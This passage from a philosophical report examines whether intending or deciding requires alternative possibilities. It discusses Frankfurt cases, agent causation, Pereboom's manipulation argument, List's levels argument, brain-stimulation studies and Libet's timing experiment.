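Others have tried to describe cases in which no sign determines the decision. In Derk Pereboom's example, Joe is considering an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a moral reason struck him with a certain force. This might happen at any moment, and even then he might go ahead. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make him decide to cheat if such a reason struck him. None does, and Joe decides to cheat. He could not have decided otherwise, since the thought he needed would have set off the device. Mele and David Robb use no sign at all. In their case, Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision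 at a set time unless Jones makes it on his own at that moment. Critics object that if this process rules out every other decision, it may be no different from one that determines what Jones decides.

Cain thinks Kane's argument depends on an ambiguity. Calling an event undetermined until it happens may mean that no single earlier moment settled it, or that even all the earlier moments taken together did not. Cain imagines an atom that moves randomly but never jumps. A controller who wants it at point P at noon leaves it alone as long as it is within a tenth of a metre of P during the last tenth of a second, within a hundredth of a metre during the last hundredth, and so on. If the atom stays within all these limits, it must be at P at noon, though its own motion did not settle this at any particular time before noon. So a controller can sometimes guarantee an undetermined event without interfering.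 Widerker's version avoids this criticism, but Cain argues that it covers only cases where Black has to know by some fixed earlier time whether to intervene.

A decision may not be like the atom in this respect, because Black would need some measure of how close Jones was to deciding, and people sometimes decide suddenly. But Cain only needs to show that Kane hasn't ruled out every case of Frankfurt's type, and he seems to have done that.

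The dilemma is less of a problem for intention than it first appears. Suppose the blush shows that something has determined Jones's decision. A libertarian will say that Jones is not to blame for it, but it would be much stranger to say that he doesn't intend to kill Smith, since he has decided to and is loading the gun. Compatibilists might object that Jones could still have decided otherwise, in the sense that he would have if he had been inclined to. But Black has removed this alternative too, because he would have stepped in if Jones had been inclined to spare Smith. So Jones intends to kill Smith, and it seems that neither a libertarian nor this kind of compatibilist can say that he was able to intend anything else.

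### Can anyone make Jones decide?

This argument assumes that Black could have made Jones decide. Alvarez (2009), in *Actions, thought-experiments and the 'Principle of alternate possibilities'*, argues that Black could not. If an earthquake makes Jim's limbs move exactly as they do when he dances the samba, Jim has not danced the samba or even moved his limbs. If one man presses another's finger against a trigger, the man who presses is the one who shoots. So causing someone's body to move is not the same as causing him to act. Alvarez thinks the same is true of the brain. Black may be able to produce the brain events that occur when Jones decides, but they would not be a decision, because a decision comes from a person's reasoning or from his response to a situation.

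Black could instead use persuasion or threats to get Jones to act, but these leave it up to Jones whether he does. Alvarez concludes that Black can bring about something that Jones can't prevent, or he can get Jones to act, but not both, because an action has to be under the agent's control at least to the extent that he can refrain from it. She notes that Frankfurt himself later wrote that people act only when they guide their movements and are in a position to intervene. In *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power*, Steward (2021) similarly argues that having some leeway is part of being the source of an action.

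In *Agency without Avoidability*, Shabo defends Frankfurt against Alvarez and Steward. An addict with an irresistible craving still seems to be doing something when he takes the drug, which is a difficulty for their view. Alvarez doubts that such cravings exist. People say "I felt an irresistible desire to slap him, but I managed to overcome it" without contradicting themselves, and the only evidence that someone couldn't resist a desire seems to be that he didn't. A more general worry is that, on their view, nobody in a deterministic world ever does anything if determinism removes the ability to refrain. Philosophers disagree about whether this consequence is acceptable.

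Even if Alvarez is right about actions, it is unclear how much this supports the alternatives claim, because her argument is about deciding, and people acquire many intentions without deciding. If Mele can acquire an intention to unlock his door without an act of forming it, perhaps Black could give Jones an intention without making him decide. Alvarez could reply that a state produced this way would not be an intention, for the same reason it would not be a decision, but she would need a separate argument for this.

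Alvarez also accepts that Black could stop Jones from deciding against the action, for example by sedating him. In Fischer's variant, a device kills Jones instantly if he is about to decide to do anything else. Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons, and the device is never triggered. Alvarez says that Jones could have refrained, because refraining requires only that it was up to him whether he shot, not that he could have decided not to shoot. Someone who could have another chocolate may simply not have one, without deciding against it. That may be right, but Jones still could not have decided to do anything other than shoot. If the alternatives claim is true of him, it is true only because he might have failed to intend anything, which is much less than having a second option to choose.

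### Bad alternatives

Black's victim is unusual. Much more often, people who say they had no choice did have one, but couldn't reasonably be expected to take it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discusses a ship's captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would voluntarily throw goods away without a special reason, Aristotle says, but any sensible person would do it to save himself and his crew. He calls such acts mixed but thinks they are more like voluntary acts, since the captain chooses at the time to throw the cargo overboard and moves his own limbs to do it. He contrasts the captain with a man carried off by the wind, who contributes nothing to what happens.

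The captain intends to throw the cargo overboard. If the crates are too heavy, he will look for a way to lift them, and if the storm dies down, he will stop. He could also keep the cargo and risk sinking, an option the storm has made terrible but has not taken away.

Threats usually work in the same way. Alvarez gives the example of someone who threatens to torture your child unless you torture another child, and calls this "an appalling choice" rather than an irresistible threat. The situation is awful because you do have to choose. She thinks we sometimes don't blame people for giving in because there are threats that nobody ought to resist. Others are less sure that ordinary language is so clear. The Encyclopedia describes Keyne, who hands over his wallet when a mugger says "your money or your life". His arm was under his control and he knew how to refuse, so in one sense he could have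 refused. But if we hold fixed that he is rational and values his life far more than his money, it is also natural to say that he had no other option. Whichever we say, he intends to hand over the wallet.

Criminal law has considered whether threats remove intention. In *Director of Public Prosecutions for Northern Ireland v Lynch* (1975), the defendant had driven IRA gunmen to a place in Belfast where they killed a policeman. He said he believed they would shoot him if he refused. A majority of the House of Lords held that he could plead duress. Lord Wilberforce, in the majority, explained that duress is added to the act and the intention and does not cancel them, since a person under duress completes the act and knows that he is doing so. This explains why the law needs a separate defence. If the threat had destroyed Lynch's intention, he could have argued that the prosecution had failed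 to prove it. The Lords withdrew the defence from all cases of murder in *R v Howe* (1987), but not because they thought threatened people lack intentions.

Someone may occasionally intend an act without choosing it. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a man decides to do something and then receives a severe threat demanding that very thing. He panics, forgets his decision, and obeys out of terror. He presumably still intends to do what the threat demands, since he does it to escape the penalty. But he thinks of nothing except the penalty, so he may not choose between obeying and refusing. Most coerced people probably do choose, like Aristotle's captain, who throws his cargo overboard in a storm to save himself and his crew.

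### "I can do no other"

When the Emperor Charles V wanted Martin Luther to renounce his criticism of the Church, Luther refused and reportedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Daniel Dennett takes Luther at his word, though no one like Black was ready to force the refusal. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) reports Dennett's view that we regard the refusal as a free choice that was fully Luther's own, even though he apparently could not have acted differently. Dennett's more ordinary example is that most people would refuse money to torture someone and would find accepting it unthinkable.

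Christian List disagrees. He thinks Luther was able to recant, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. Luther had a genuine choice between an option he strongly endorsed and one he rejected just as strongly. On this reading, Luther's conscience is somewhat like the captain's storm, since it made an option unacceptable without removing it.

Philosophers who think that responsibility requires alternatives can also say that Luther deserves praise because his earlier choices, made when he did have alternatives, gave him the character that later left him none. This may be a good account of praise, but it doesn't support the claim that intention requires alternatives. If Luther intended to refuse and could not have done or intended anything else at that moment, the claim is false of him, however he acquired his character.

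List's reading seems more plausible for Luther. He was answering a demand to recant, so he had been presented with the option, and people often say "I can't" when they mean they won't consider something. The reading is less convincing for the mother who sees her child fall into a pond, if her love really makes it impossible for her not to jump in. We might not be able to tell these cases apart, since someone who can't do otherwise may behave the same way as someone who firmly refuses to.

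Dennett and List assume that Luther intended to refuse. We can apparently be confident of this before we know whether he was able to recant, which suggests that being able to recant is not part of what we mean by intending to refuse. Alvarez could answer that we are confident only because we assume he was able to keep silent, as we do with nearly everyone who speaks.

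## A hand moving a stick that moves a stone: human choice and deterministic causes

When a man pushes a stone with a stick, the stick moves the stone, his hand moves the stick, and he moves his hand. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm borrowed this example from Aristotle in a lecture, *Human Freedom and the Self* (Chisholm, 1964), to ask what the man contributes. His hand moves because his muscles contract, and they contract because of events in his brain. If a chain of earlier events caused those brain events, the man may be one more link in it, like the stick.

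A person who uses a stick to move a stone intends to move it, and may have thought about it first and decided to do it. But the stick has no options, and if determinism is true, it is hard to see how the person has any either.

### The consequence argument

Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known version of this worry, the consequence argument, in 1975. Applied to the man with the stick, it runs roughly as follows.

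1. If determinism is true, the state of the world a million years ago and the laws of nature together entail that the man pushes the stone today.
2. Nobody has any choice about what the world was like a million years ago.
3. Nobody has any choice about what the laws of nature are.
4. Nobody has any choice about what entails what, since that is a matter of logic.
5. If nobody has any choice about certain facts, or about whether those facts entail a further fact, then nobody has any choice about the further fact.
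6. So if determinism is true, the man has no choice about pushing the stone.

"Choice" here means having options. The argument is consistent with the man having decided to push the stone and intending to push it. It casts doubt on his intention only if intending to do something requires having options.

Many compatibilists reject the fifth step because they take "could have done otherwise" to mean that the person would have done otherwise if he had chosen to, as Jonathan Edwards and G. E. Moore did. On this reading, the man had a choice about the stone, since he would have left it alone if he had chosen to. He had no choice about the distant past or the laws of nature, which would have been the same whatever he chose. So the premises about the past and the laws are true, but the conclusion is false.

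Chisholm objects that someone might satisfy this condition and still have had no alternative. He imagines a murderer who would not have fired if he had chosen not to, but who could not have chosen not to. It seems wrong to say he could have held his fire. Chisholm notes that a dam that bursts in a flood would also have stayed intact without the flood. To show that the murderer had an alternative, the compatibilist has to add that he could have chosen otherwise, and analyzing "could have chosen" the same way raises the question again.

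Some compatibilists accept that people have only the conditional ability to do otherwise and deny that anyone should want more. In *Jail Break* (Clark, 2022), Thomas Clark considers his own support for a universal basic income. He might have rejected the idea if someone had given him different arguments. But he does not wish that he could have rejected it with exactly the same arguments, beliefs and priorities, because his conclusion would then not reliably reflect his reasons. Clark seems right about what is worth wanting, but accepting his view means conceding to van Inwagen that only one outcome was possible in the actual circumstances.

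### The man as a cause

Chisholm thought that nobody is responsible for an act if other events caused every part of it, or if some essential part of it had no cause at all. If a murderer's beliefs and desires caused him to fire, he argued, the man could no more have avoided it than a dam could have avoided bursting. If nothing caused the shot, the man isn't responsible for it either. To avoid both results, Chisholm proposed that the man himself, who is not an event, caused the shot.

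Chisholm used medieval terms to distinguish two kinds of causation. In transeunt causation, one event causes another, as when the motion of the stick causes the motion of the stone. In immanent causation, an agent causes an event. Most of the causation in Aristotle's example is transeunt, including what happens between the muscles and the hand. But Chisholm held that at least one event, presumably in the brain, was caused by the man and not by any other event. Philosophers now call this agent causation, and Timothy O'Connor is one of its best-known later defenders.

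An obvious objection is that the man does nothing to his brain and may not even know he has one. Chisholm replied that people make many things happen without doing them in the ordinary sense. Someone who picks up a stick also stirs the air, frees some blades of grass from its weight and moves a shadow, perhaps without noticing. He makes a brain event happen in this way too, but the brain event causes the stick to move, whereas the air moves because the stick does.

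It is harder to say what it means for the man to cause the brain event. It can't mean that some earlier event in him, such as an effort of will, produced it, since that event would then be the cause. Chisholm admitted that the man did nothing further to cause it. He saw that this makes it hard to say how the man's causing the event differs from the event just happening, but he thought event causation was no clearer. We can equally ask what "the flood caused the dam to burst" adds to "the flood came and then the dam burst". Following Thomas Reid, he suggested that we get the idea of a cause from our own power to produce effects, which would make agent causation the clearer of the two.

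Course notes from the University of Notre Dame respond that the question seems to have answers for event causation that it lacks for agent causation. We might say that dams of that kind regularly burst under floods of that kind, and that this one would have held without the flood. It is hard to say anything similar about the man, because he was also there a minute earlier, when the brain event did not occur. We could add that he had just noticed the stone or begun to want it moved, but these are themselves events. Chisholm's comparison therefore shows that causation in general is puzzling, but it does not remove the extra puzzle about agents.

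Another question in the notes is whether anything causes the man's causing of the brain event. If he causes that too, he must also cause his causing of it, and so on. Chisholm answered that nothing causes it, and that "each of us, when we act, is a prime mover unmoved". But then it may seem to be luck that the man caused this event and not another.

The philosopher Gregg Caruso explains the worry about luck in a debate published as *Free Will* (List, Caruso and Clark, 2020). Farah has an important meeting at work tomorrow, and a friend is in town for just that day, so she has good reasons both to go to work and to call in sick. Suppose nothing determines what she does, and God rewinds history to just before her decision and lets it run again. She may do something different this time, although nothing about her has changed. Caruso concludes that nothing about Farah ensures one result over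 the other. He aims this argument at theories on which only events are causes. He allows that agent causation could in theory give her the missing control, but he thinks it conflicts with our best scientific theories.

Kokko (2023) is more critical in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*. Suppose someone sees good reasons to do A and none to do B, but his reasons don't determine that he will do A. He may then do B. Kokko argues that being the cause of B would be no comfort to him, because the control people want is the ability to act on their reasons.

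Chisholm's lecture contains a partial reply. An ancient author said that Cato was good because he could not be otherwise. Reid thought this praised Cato's constitution rather than Cato, and Chisholm preferred to say that Cato had the power to do wrong but used his power only for good. Someone can have the power to act against their reasons without ever using it. Kokko could answer that an unused power does no harm but adds nothing to Cato's control. Neither side of this dispute gives us a reason to doubt that Farah has an intention. Once she has decided to see her friend, she will arrange where to meet and think of something to tell her manager, whether or not her decision was a matter of luck.

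### Rusting iron and hunting spiders

Helen Steward, who argued against Frankfurt that acting requires some leeway, also distinguishes agents from the rest of nature, but by the kind of power they have. In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, she notes that people speak of oxygen and water acting on iron when it rusts, though we could equally say that the iron acts on them. Once they come into contact, rust is inevitable. Copper sulphate has the power to dissolve in water, but once it is in water it can't do anything else. Steward, following the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus, calls these one-way powers. Her power to raise her arm is two-way, because in exactly the present conditions she can raise it or not. She describes inanimate things as manifesting their powers and reserves "exert" for agents.

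If agency means settling for oneself what happens next, determinism excludes it. Steward therefore thinks philosophers start with the wrong question when they ask whether determinism is compatible with free will. Free will involves things like choosing one's values, which only humans do, but many other animals also settle for themselves what happens next. A dog, for example, can urinate now or run after a stick someone has just thrown. Instinct gives it both goals but doesn't fix which it will pursue first.

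Steward's most striking example is *Portia*, a jumping spider that eats other spiders. In a rainforest in northeastern Australia, Stim Wilcox and Robert Jackson watched one try and fail to lure its prey from the centre of a web. It disappeared for about an hour, then emerged on a rock above the web, lowered itself on a thread and swung in to eat the other spider. Steward sees signs of planning here, and of an intention that lasted while the prey was out of sight. The goal was instinctive, but she thinks the spider chose the means on the spot.

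The detour is good evidence that *Portia* is flexible, meaning that it does different things in different circumstances. The detour doesn't show that the spider has a two-way power, which would mean it could have done something different in exactly the same circumstances. Nobody can recreate those circumstances to test this, and a deterministic nervous system that was sensitive enough to the position of the web and the rock might produce the same hunt.

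Steward could reply that her case for indeterminism rests on what we mean by an agent, which is something that makes things go one way when they might have gone another, and not on observing spiders. On that meaning, if the state of the world last year already fixed the spider's route, the spider did not settle it this morning. Compatibilists disagree, because they think a spider can settle its route by looking around and responding to what it sees, even if earlier events ensured that it would. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) lists seven philosophers who have published answers to Steward, including Helen Beebee and Randolph Clarke.

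Steward's account also has to distinguish agents from things that are merely unpredictable. A radioactive atom may or may not decay in the next minute, and perhaps nothing in the present determines which, yet no one thinks the atom settles whether it decays. Steward would say that what happens is up to the spider but not up to the atom. She connects this with the problems animals face, which often have no single best solution. When two routes are equally good, a spider that might take either is not acting against its reasons, so Kokko's complaint doesn't apply. This helps with routes and webs, but less with cases where one option is clearly better, as when a man could step out of the way of a car and, on Steward's view, could equally have stayed where he was.

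### Having the right causes

On Davidson's causal theory of action, the man with the stick is a link in the causal chain, but a very unusual one. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza have tried to explain what makes such links unusual. They hold that an act someone is responsible for comes from a mechanism that is moderately responsive to reasons. Roughly, a person acting from such a mechanism recognises a range of reasons, including moral ones, and would have acted differently in at least some situations where there was good reason to.

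This gives an answer to Chisholm's comparison of the murderer with the dam. A man pushing a stone towards a slope will normally stop if he sees a child at the bottom, whereas the dam will burst whether or not there is a village below it. His movements depend on his circumstances in a way that the dam's do not, and this can be true even if the past determined both. The condition also concerns the process that actually operates, so Frankfurt's Jones can satisfy it without having had an alternative, because his own deliberation produced his vote while Black stood by.

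The usual objection is that the agent disappears. If beliefs and desires cause an intention, and the intention causes a movement, there seems to be nothing left for the man to do. Steward complains that the mechanistic picture makes us "mere arenas" in which chemical and electrical reactions take place. (Caruso also speaks of a disappearing agent, but he means that nobody settles the outcome when an action is undetermined.)

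Clark replies that a person whose deliberation is fully determined is still not a "mere conduit". We could not explain what the man did without including his weighing of reasons, and a different person in his place would have done something else. The objection also seems to require a further act by the man, which no account provides. On a causal theory, the man moves the stick when his desire and intention guide his hand in the right way, and he has nothing further to do. Chisholm, too, held that the man does nothing further to bring about the brain event. A causal theorist must still explain what "the right way" is, and Davidson's unnerved climber shows that this is difficult.

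### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

Pereboom has a more serious objection to the causal view. He describes four situations in which a Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons.

- In Case 1, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know that as a result he will certainly decide to kill her.
- In Case 2, neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him at the start to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't interfere later.
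- In Case 3, strict training at home and in his community had the same effect.
- In Case 4, Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

Pereboom stipulates that in every case Plum responds to reasons and meets the other conditions compatibilists have proposed. He expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no case differs from the next in a way that could make Plum responsible, so Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. Some compatibilists, including Michael McKenna, are prepared to answer that a manipulated Plum can be free and responsible.

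Buckareff argues instead that in Case 1 Plum doesn't even exercise intentional agency. He supports this with an example from Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and then decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses that will carry them out. The man's body does what he intended, but philosophers widely agree that he has not acted, because his intention led to the movement only through another person's decision. Buckareff thinks Case 1 has the same structure, since Plum intends to make up his mind and the neuroscientists control how it gets made up. He says a process is an exercise of someone's agency only if it begins with that person's own intention and that person guides it to the end. Plum meets only the first condition, because the neuroscientists guide the process.

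On this view, the trouble in Case 1 comes from the neuroscientists taking over, not from determinism. They would still have taken over if the button had only made the murder likely. In Case 4, the past determines what Plum does, but no one else is using him to carry out a plan. Buckareff accepts some kinds of outside help. If Plum had brain damage and a reliable implant did the work of the missing tissue, he would still make his own decisions, because the implant has no aims that compete with his.

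A cause does seem to differ in an important way from a controller, but Buckareff's use of the distinction is open to question. Pereboom's neuroscientists press their button before Plum deliberates and then leave him alone. Their intervention looks less like that of Peacocke's neurophysiologist, who produces the movement himself, than like a drug that makes someone callous for an afternoon but still lets him reason. Buckareff describes the neuroscientists as intervening once Plum has begun to decide, so his version of the case is closer to Peacocke's than Pereboom's is.

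Pereboom also claims that it would make no difference if a machine that arose by chance manipulated Plum instead. Buckareff says that a device can undermine agency by carrying out its designer's intentions, but this machine would have no designer. If Plum keeps his agency when the machine manipulates him but loses it when the neuroscientists do exactly the same thing to his brain, then whether he acts depends on facts that make no difference to what happens in his brain. Buckareff might accept this, since he classifies processes by everything that takes part in them. He also mostly sets aside Cases 2 and 3, and admits that Pereboom could start the argument from Case 2, though he expects that version to be less persuasive.

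Buckareff denies that Plum decided to kill Ms White, but he says throughout that Plum acquires the intention to kill her. If Buckareff is right, Plum intends to kill her without having decided to, and he has that intention because other people decided that he should have it. This would be another counterexample to the decision claim, and a stranger one than Mele's example of his office door.

### One state of mind, two futures

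Christian List agrees with van Inwagen that free will requires real alternatives, and with compatibilists that it can exist in a world with deterministic physics. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, he gives three conditions for free will that are each necessary and together sufficient. A being must be an intentional agent, which acts on goals and beliefs, it must have alternative possibilities to choose from, and its intentions must cause its actions, in the sense that it would have acted differently without them. He argues that determinism in physics doesn't rule out alternative possibilities, because a system can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another.

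A small model shows how. Suppose a man's brain and surroundings can be in one of four exact physical states, or microstates. State 1 always leads to state 3, and state 2 always leads to state 4.

| Microstate now | State of mind now | Microstate next | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wants a hot drink, knows there is tea and coffee | 3 | Makes tea |
| 2 | Wants a hot drink, knows there is tea and coffee | 4 | Makes coffee |

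The model is physically deterministic, since each microstate has exactly one successor. But states 1 and 2 are the same state of mind, just as different arrangements of molecules can have the same temperature. A psychologist who describes the man completely in psychological terms will find that this one state of mind can lead to either of two actions. List's own diagram works the same way, but has six moments in time and up to three microstates for each larger state.

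The natural objection is that this openness is only ignorance, since anyone who knew that the man was in state 1 would know that he was going to make tea. List replies that this merely repeats that the system is deterministic at the level of physics. It is still indeterministic at the psychological level, in the sense that the man's state of mind doesn't fix his action. List also suggests that there may be no lowest level of description. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that there could coherently be an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, in which case it would make no sense to ask whether the world is deterministic without specifying a level.

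Even so, one deterministic level seems to be enough for the consequence argument. The distant past and the laws of nature put the man in state 1, he had no choice about that, and state 1 leads to tea. Kokko similarly objects that the lower-level facts hold, and the world behaves in accordance with them, whatever level we use to describe it. List could reply that "having a choice" is a psychological concept, so it is a mistake to apply it to microstates. But we often ask whether people have a choice about things we describe physically, such as the temperature of a room or the position of a stone, and it is not obvious why a brain state should be different.

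### Coins, weather and wine

Even if List is right about levels, branching futures are very common. A coin spinning in the air at about head height may land heads or tails. That description fits many exact combinations of speed and height, some of which end in heads and others in tails, even if the mechanics is deterministic. Warm, humid weather may or may not bring rain by evening. The coin and the weather have more than one possible future by the same test that the man at breakfast passes, but neither chooses anything.

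List would agree. He distinguishes randomness, which coins and photons can show, from having options, which only an agent can. He also requires that the agent's intentions make a difference to what happens. So the levels argument can at most remove an obstacle to choice. The man differs from the coin because he has goals and beliefs and acts because of them. Davidson and Fischer had already said this without relying on the branching.

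Caruso argues that the branching may even be unwelcome. If Farah's state of mind leaves open whether she goes to her meeting, then whether she goes is a matter of luck. If her reasons settle it, then her psychology is deterministic, and List accepts that determinism at this level would refute his theory. List answers that an option can be possible even if the agent does not endorse it. He almost never orders alcohol at restaurants, and his friends can predict this, but he could still order a glass of wine. Since his intention to have water makes the difference and wine remains possible, his ordering water is neither necessary nor a matter of luck.

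This fairly describes how most people think about ordering drinks, but List's own model sets a stricter condition. For wine to be possible, there must be at least one microstate in which he has exactly the same state of mind, including his settled preference for water, and which still leads to his ordering wine. Neither wine being on the menu nor his being a free and reasonable person shows that such a microstate exists. If one does, it leads him to order what he doesn't want, for no reason that psychology could identify.

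This is why Kokko suspects that List's theory combines "the worst of both worlds", since only one option is physically possible and the choice is random with respect to the person's reasons. He suggests letting the step from reasons to choice be deterministic and locating the openness elsewhere in the psychological description. List and Wlodek Rabinowicz already accept a related limit, that acting freely requires the ability to do otherwise but not the ability to do otherwise *freely*, since a person may endorse only one of the options. MacBride (2023) notes in *Choice Paralysis* that, on their view, the mother in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, whom an SS officer forces to choose which of her children to save, does not choose freely because she can't endorse either option. She still makes a choice, since she has two options and settles on one, so free choice in their sense is narrower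 than choice as this report uses the word.

### Does explaining people by their reasons require real options?

List has a further argument, which doesn't depend on the model. Suppose one taxi driver takes him to Victoria Station on Monday and another takes him to King's Cross on Tuesday. In terms of particles, the two journeys have almost nothing in common. But we can easily explain both by saying that each driver understood where he wanted to go and intended to take him there. The social sciences explain most behaviour in this way, and List thinks such explanations typically have three parts: people face two or more options, they deliberate about them, quickly or slowly, and they select one that makes sense given their beliefs and goals. Without two or more options, deliberating and selecting would have no purpose. He doubts that we could call something an agent if we thought it never had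 more than one option.

He then argues that if our best explanations can't do without something, and it is compatible with the rest of science, we have reason to regard it as real. Physicists believe in electrons for this reason, and no one doubts that unemployment exists just because it doesn't appear in quantum mechanics. In the March 2025 version of his paper on free will and AI, List writes that if we gave up on options, we would have to explain what people do in the way we explain the motion of planets or the diffusion of heat.

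The social psychologist Cory Clark disagrees with List about what social scientists do. In her contribution to the debate that List and colleagues published, she argues that a scientist who wants to know why someone drank tea will look beyond "she wanted tea" to the causes of that wish, such as genes, upbringing, the time of day and the price of coffee. On her view, if the person could still have had coffee when all of these were the same, her drinking tea would be noise, which can't explain anything. List replies that a person can have an option and still be predictable, and gives his own avoidance of wine as an example. This answers the complaint about noise, but it doesn't show that Clark's explanations need more than one possible outcome. She can mention that coffee was available at a certain price without supposing that this person, in exactly this condition, might have bought it.

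The philosopher Gideon Rosen asks whether it would be enough for people to *believe* they have several options. List thinks it would not. Economists distinguish the options available to a person from the smaller set she considers, so their theories must include options that exist whether or not she thinks of them. He adds that on Rosen's suggestion, everyone who deliberates would be systematically mistaken.

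List is right that some explanations need more than imagined options. If a shopper overpays because she didn't notice a cheaper brand on the next shelf, the cheaper brand must have been there. But calling it "available" seems to mean only that she would have got it if she had reached for it. This is Edwards and Moore's conditional sense, in which options can exist even in a fully deterministic world. The economist's explanation would be just as good whether or not the shopper's exact state of mind could have led to either purchase. The success of such explanations is therefore evidence that options are real in some sense, but not in the stronger sense that List's theory requires.

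Some actions can also be explained even though the agent had no alternative in either sense. Frankfurt's Jones could not have voted differently even if he had been inclined to, but he votes Republican because he thinks the Republican will govern better. This explanation refers only to what he believes and wants, and the two names he thinks he is choosing between.

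## Intentions produced by electrodes and timed by a clock

In Frankfurt's story, Black could make Jones decide by manipulating his brain, though he never needs to. Michel Desmurget and a team of French neuroscientists did something slightly similar to seven real patients, who were awake under local anaesthetic while surgeons removed their brain tumours. Surgeons often stimulate the brain with electrodes during such operations to reduce the risk of complications, and the patients had agreed to it.

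Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, reports that when current was applied to the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients felt a strong desire to move an arm, a hand, a foot or their lips, but did not move. Without prompting, they used words such as "will", "desire" and "wanting to". Stronger currents at these sites convinced patients that they had moved. One man, who had felt a desire to lick his lips after a weak current, now said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" Recordings from the patients' muscles showed no movement.

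According to Discover's report on how scientists *found a part of the brain that makes you want to move*, after a weak pulse a researcher asked a 76-year-old man whether he had moved. "No," he said. "I had a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth." Desmurget suggests the stronger pulses created an illusion because the current passed through areas that simulate how an intended movement will unfold.

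Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, had the opposite effect. One patient flexed his left wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, but when the surgeons asked if he had felt anything, he said no. Higher currents produced stronger movements, which the patients still didn't notice. These movements are not actions, just as a sleeper's arm rising when someone tickles him is not an action.

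Earlier work had produced urges by stimulating a different part of the brain, the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements that people make of their own accord. In *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991) mapped this area by placing grids of electrodes on the inner surfaces of the brain's hemispheres in 13 patients with severe epilepsy. They found that it is laid out like a body, with the legs at the back, the arms in the middle, and the head and face at the front. According to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, a weak current gave patients an urge to move a particular part of the body, and a stronger current at the same point made the muscles contract. Yong adds that these urges felt irrepressible, as though they went beyond the patient's own will, whereas Desmurget's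 patients seemed to want the movement themselves.

### Is a felt urge an intention?

Someone who intends to do something is settled on doing it. Nothing the 76-year-old said implies that he was settled on rolling his tongue. He may have noticed the desire and thought that tongue-rolling was an odd thing to do during brain surgery. People often have desires they don't intend to act on. A woman at a concert can have a powerful urge to cough while intending not to, and the same could be true of Fried's patients, who felt their urges as something alien.

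The criterion of guiding further planning is harder to apply, because licking one's lips takes no planning. But an intention to act at once should at least guide the action, and Desmurget's patients did nothing. One could reply that the current produced a real intention, which failed because the areas that carry out intentions were not involved. In that case we might expect the patients to say that they had tried to move, or had been about to, and to be surprised when nothing happened, but they reported only wanting to move.

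The man who thought he had talked took the movement to be his own, but he had to ask what he had said. People who speak on purpose normally know what they are saying, and Anscombe's test for intentional action depends on this kind of knowledge, which the man lacked.

The current may also have produced an awareness of intending without any intention. Yong notes that people with damage to the parietal cortex can tell when they start to move but not when they decided to, which suggests that the region has more to do with noticing intentions than with forming them. *Free will debates* points out that nobody tested whether the stimulated patients could tell feelings produced by the current from their own intentions. *Impaired awareness of motor intention in functional neurological disorder* reports a hypothesis closer to the opposite view, that the parietal cortex has a role in "pure intention"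 and that the feelings evoked there arise at an earlier stage than the urges from the supplementary motor area. It also says that researchers disagree about which region is key to voluntary action.

The evidence is thin. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* notes that one of Desmurget's patients had a tumour close to the stimulated site, which may have changed how that part of the brain was organised. In the paper's own experiment, magnetic pulses over the parietal cortex of healthy people produced no sensation of movement. This was not a direct test, because the pulses mostly went to a different part of the region and lasted half a second instead of four, and the experiment examined whether people felt a movement rather than whether they wanted to move.

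If these feelings were intentions, they would be another counterexample to the decision claim, since none of the patients had decided on anything. But the feelings seem more likely to have been desires. These cases therefore don't resolve Alvarez's doubt about whether Black could make Jones decide, because nobody has yet used an electrode to give a person an intention, let alone to make someone decide.

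### Libet's clock

Researchers using electrodes stimulate the brain and ask what the person feels. Benjamin Libet and his colleagues started from the feeling instead, in an experiment they published in 1983. They asked people to flex their right wrist whenever they wished, without planning when, and recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The participants also watched a spot circle a clock face about once every two and a half seconds. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the intention to move. *Action fluency and conscious intention* quotes Libet's description of this moment as "the time of appearance of their urge to move".

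Scientists already knew that a slow build-up of brain activity, the readiness potential, comes before voluntary movements. It is too faint to see reliably in a single recording, so researchers line up many recordings by the moment of movement and average them. In Libet's unplanned trials, it began on average about 550 milliseconds before the muscles moved. Participants reported first feeling the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement, which Libet corrected to 150 because he thought the reports were slightly early. On the uncorrected figures, the build-up began about a third of a second before participants felt the urge.

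Libet concluded that the brain "decides" to start the movement, or at least to prepare it, before the person is aware of any decision. He thought people could still consciously veto the movement, so he did not deny free will altogether. Others argue that if these decisions are unconscious, probably all decisions are, and that an unconscious decision can't be free.

On Libet's view, the participants did decide, but earlier than they thought. Even if he was right about the timing, every intention in his laboratory could have come from a decision, so his conclusion does not imply that people intend without deciding.

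The timing is open to question because it depends on how well people can match a feeling to the position of a moving spot, and the feeling may not have a sharp beginning. According to *Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness*, what people attend to affects both how they prepare a movement and when they report intending it.

### An urge or a decision?

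Mele has taken part in an experiment like Libet's. In a chapter of *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience*, edited by Feltz, Missal and Sims (2020), he recalls that he waited for an urge to flex and never noticed one. To have something to report, he began silently saying "now!" just before each movement and noted where the clock hand was when he said it. He thinks of the "now!" as expressing a decision.

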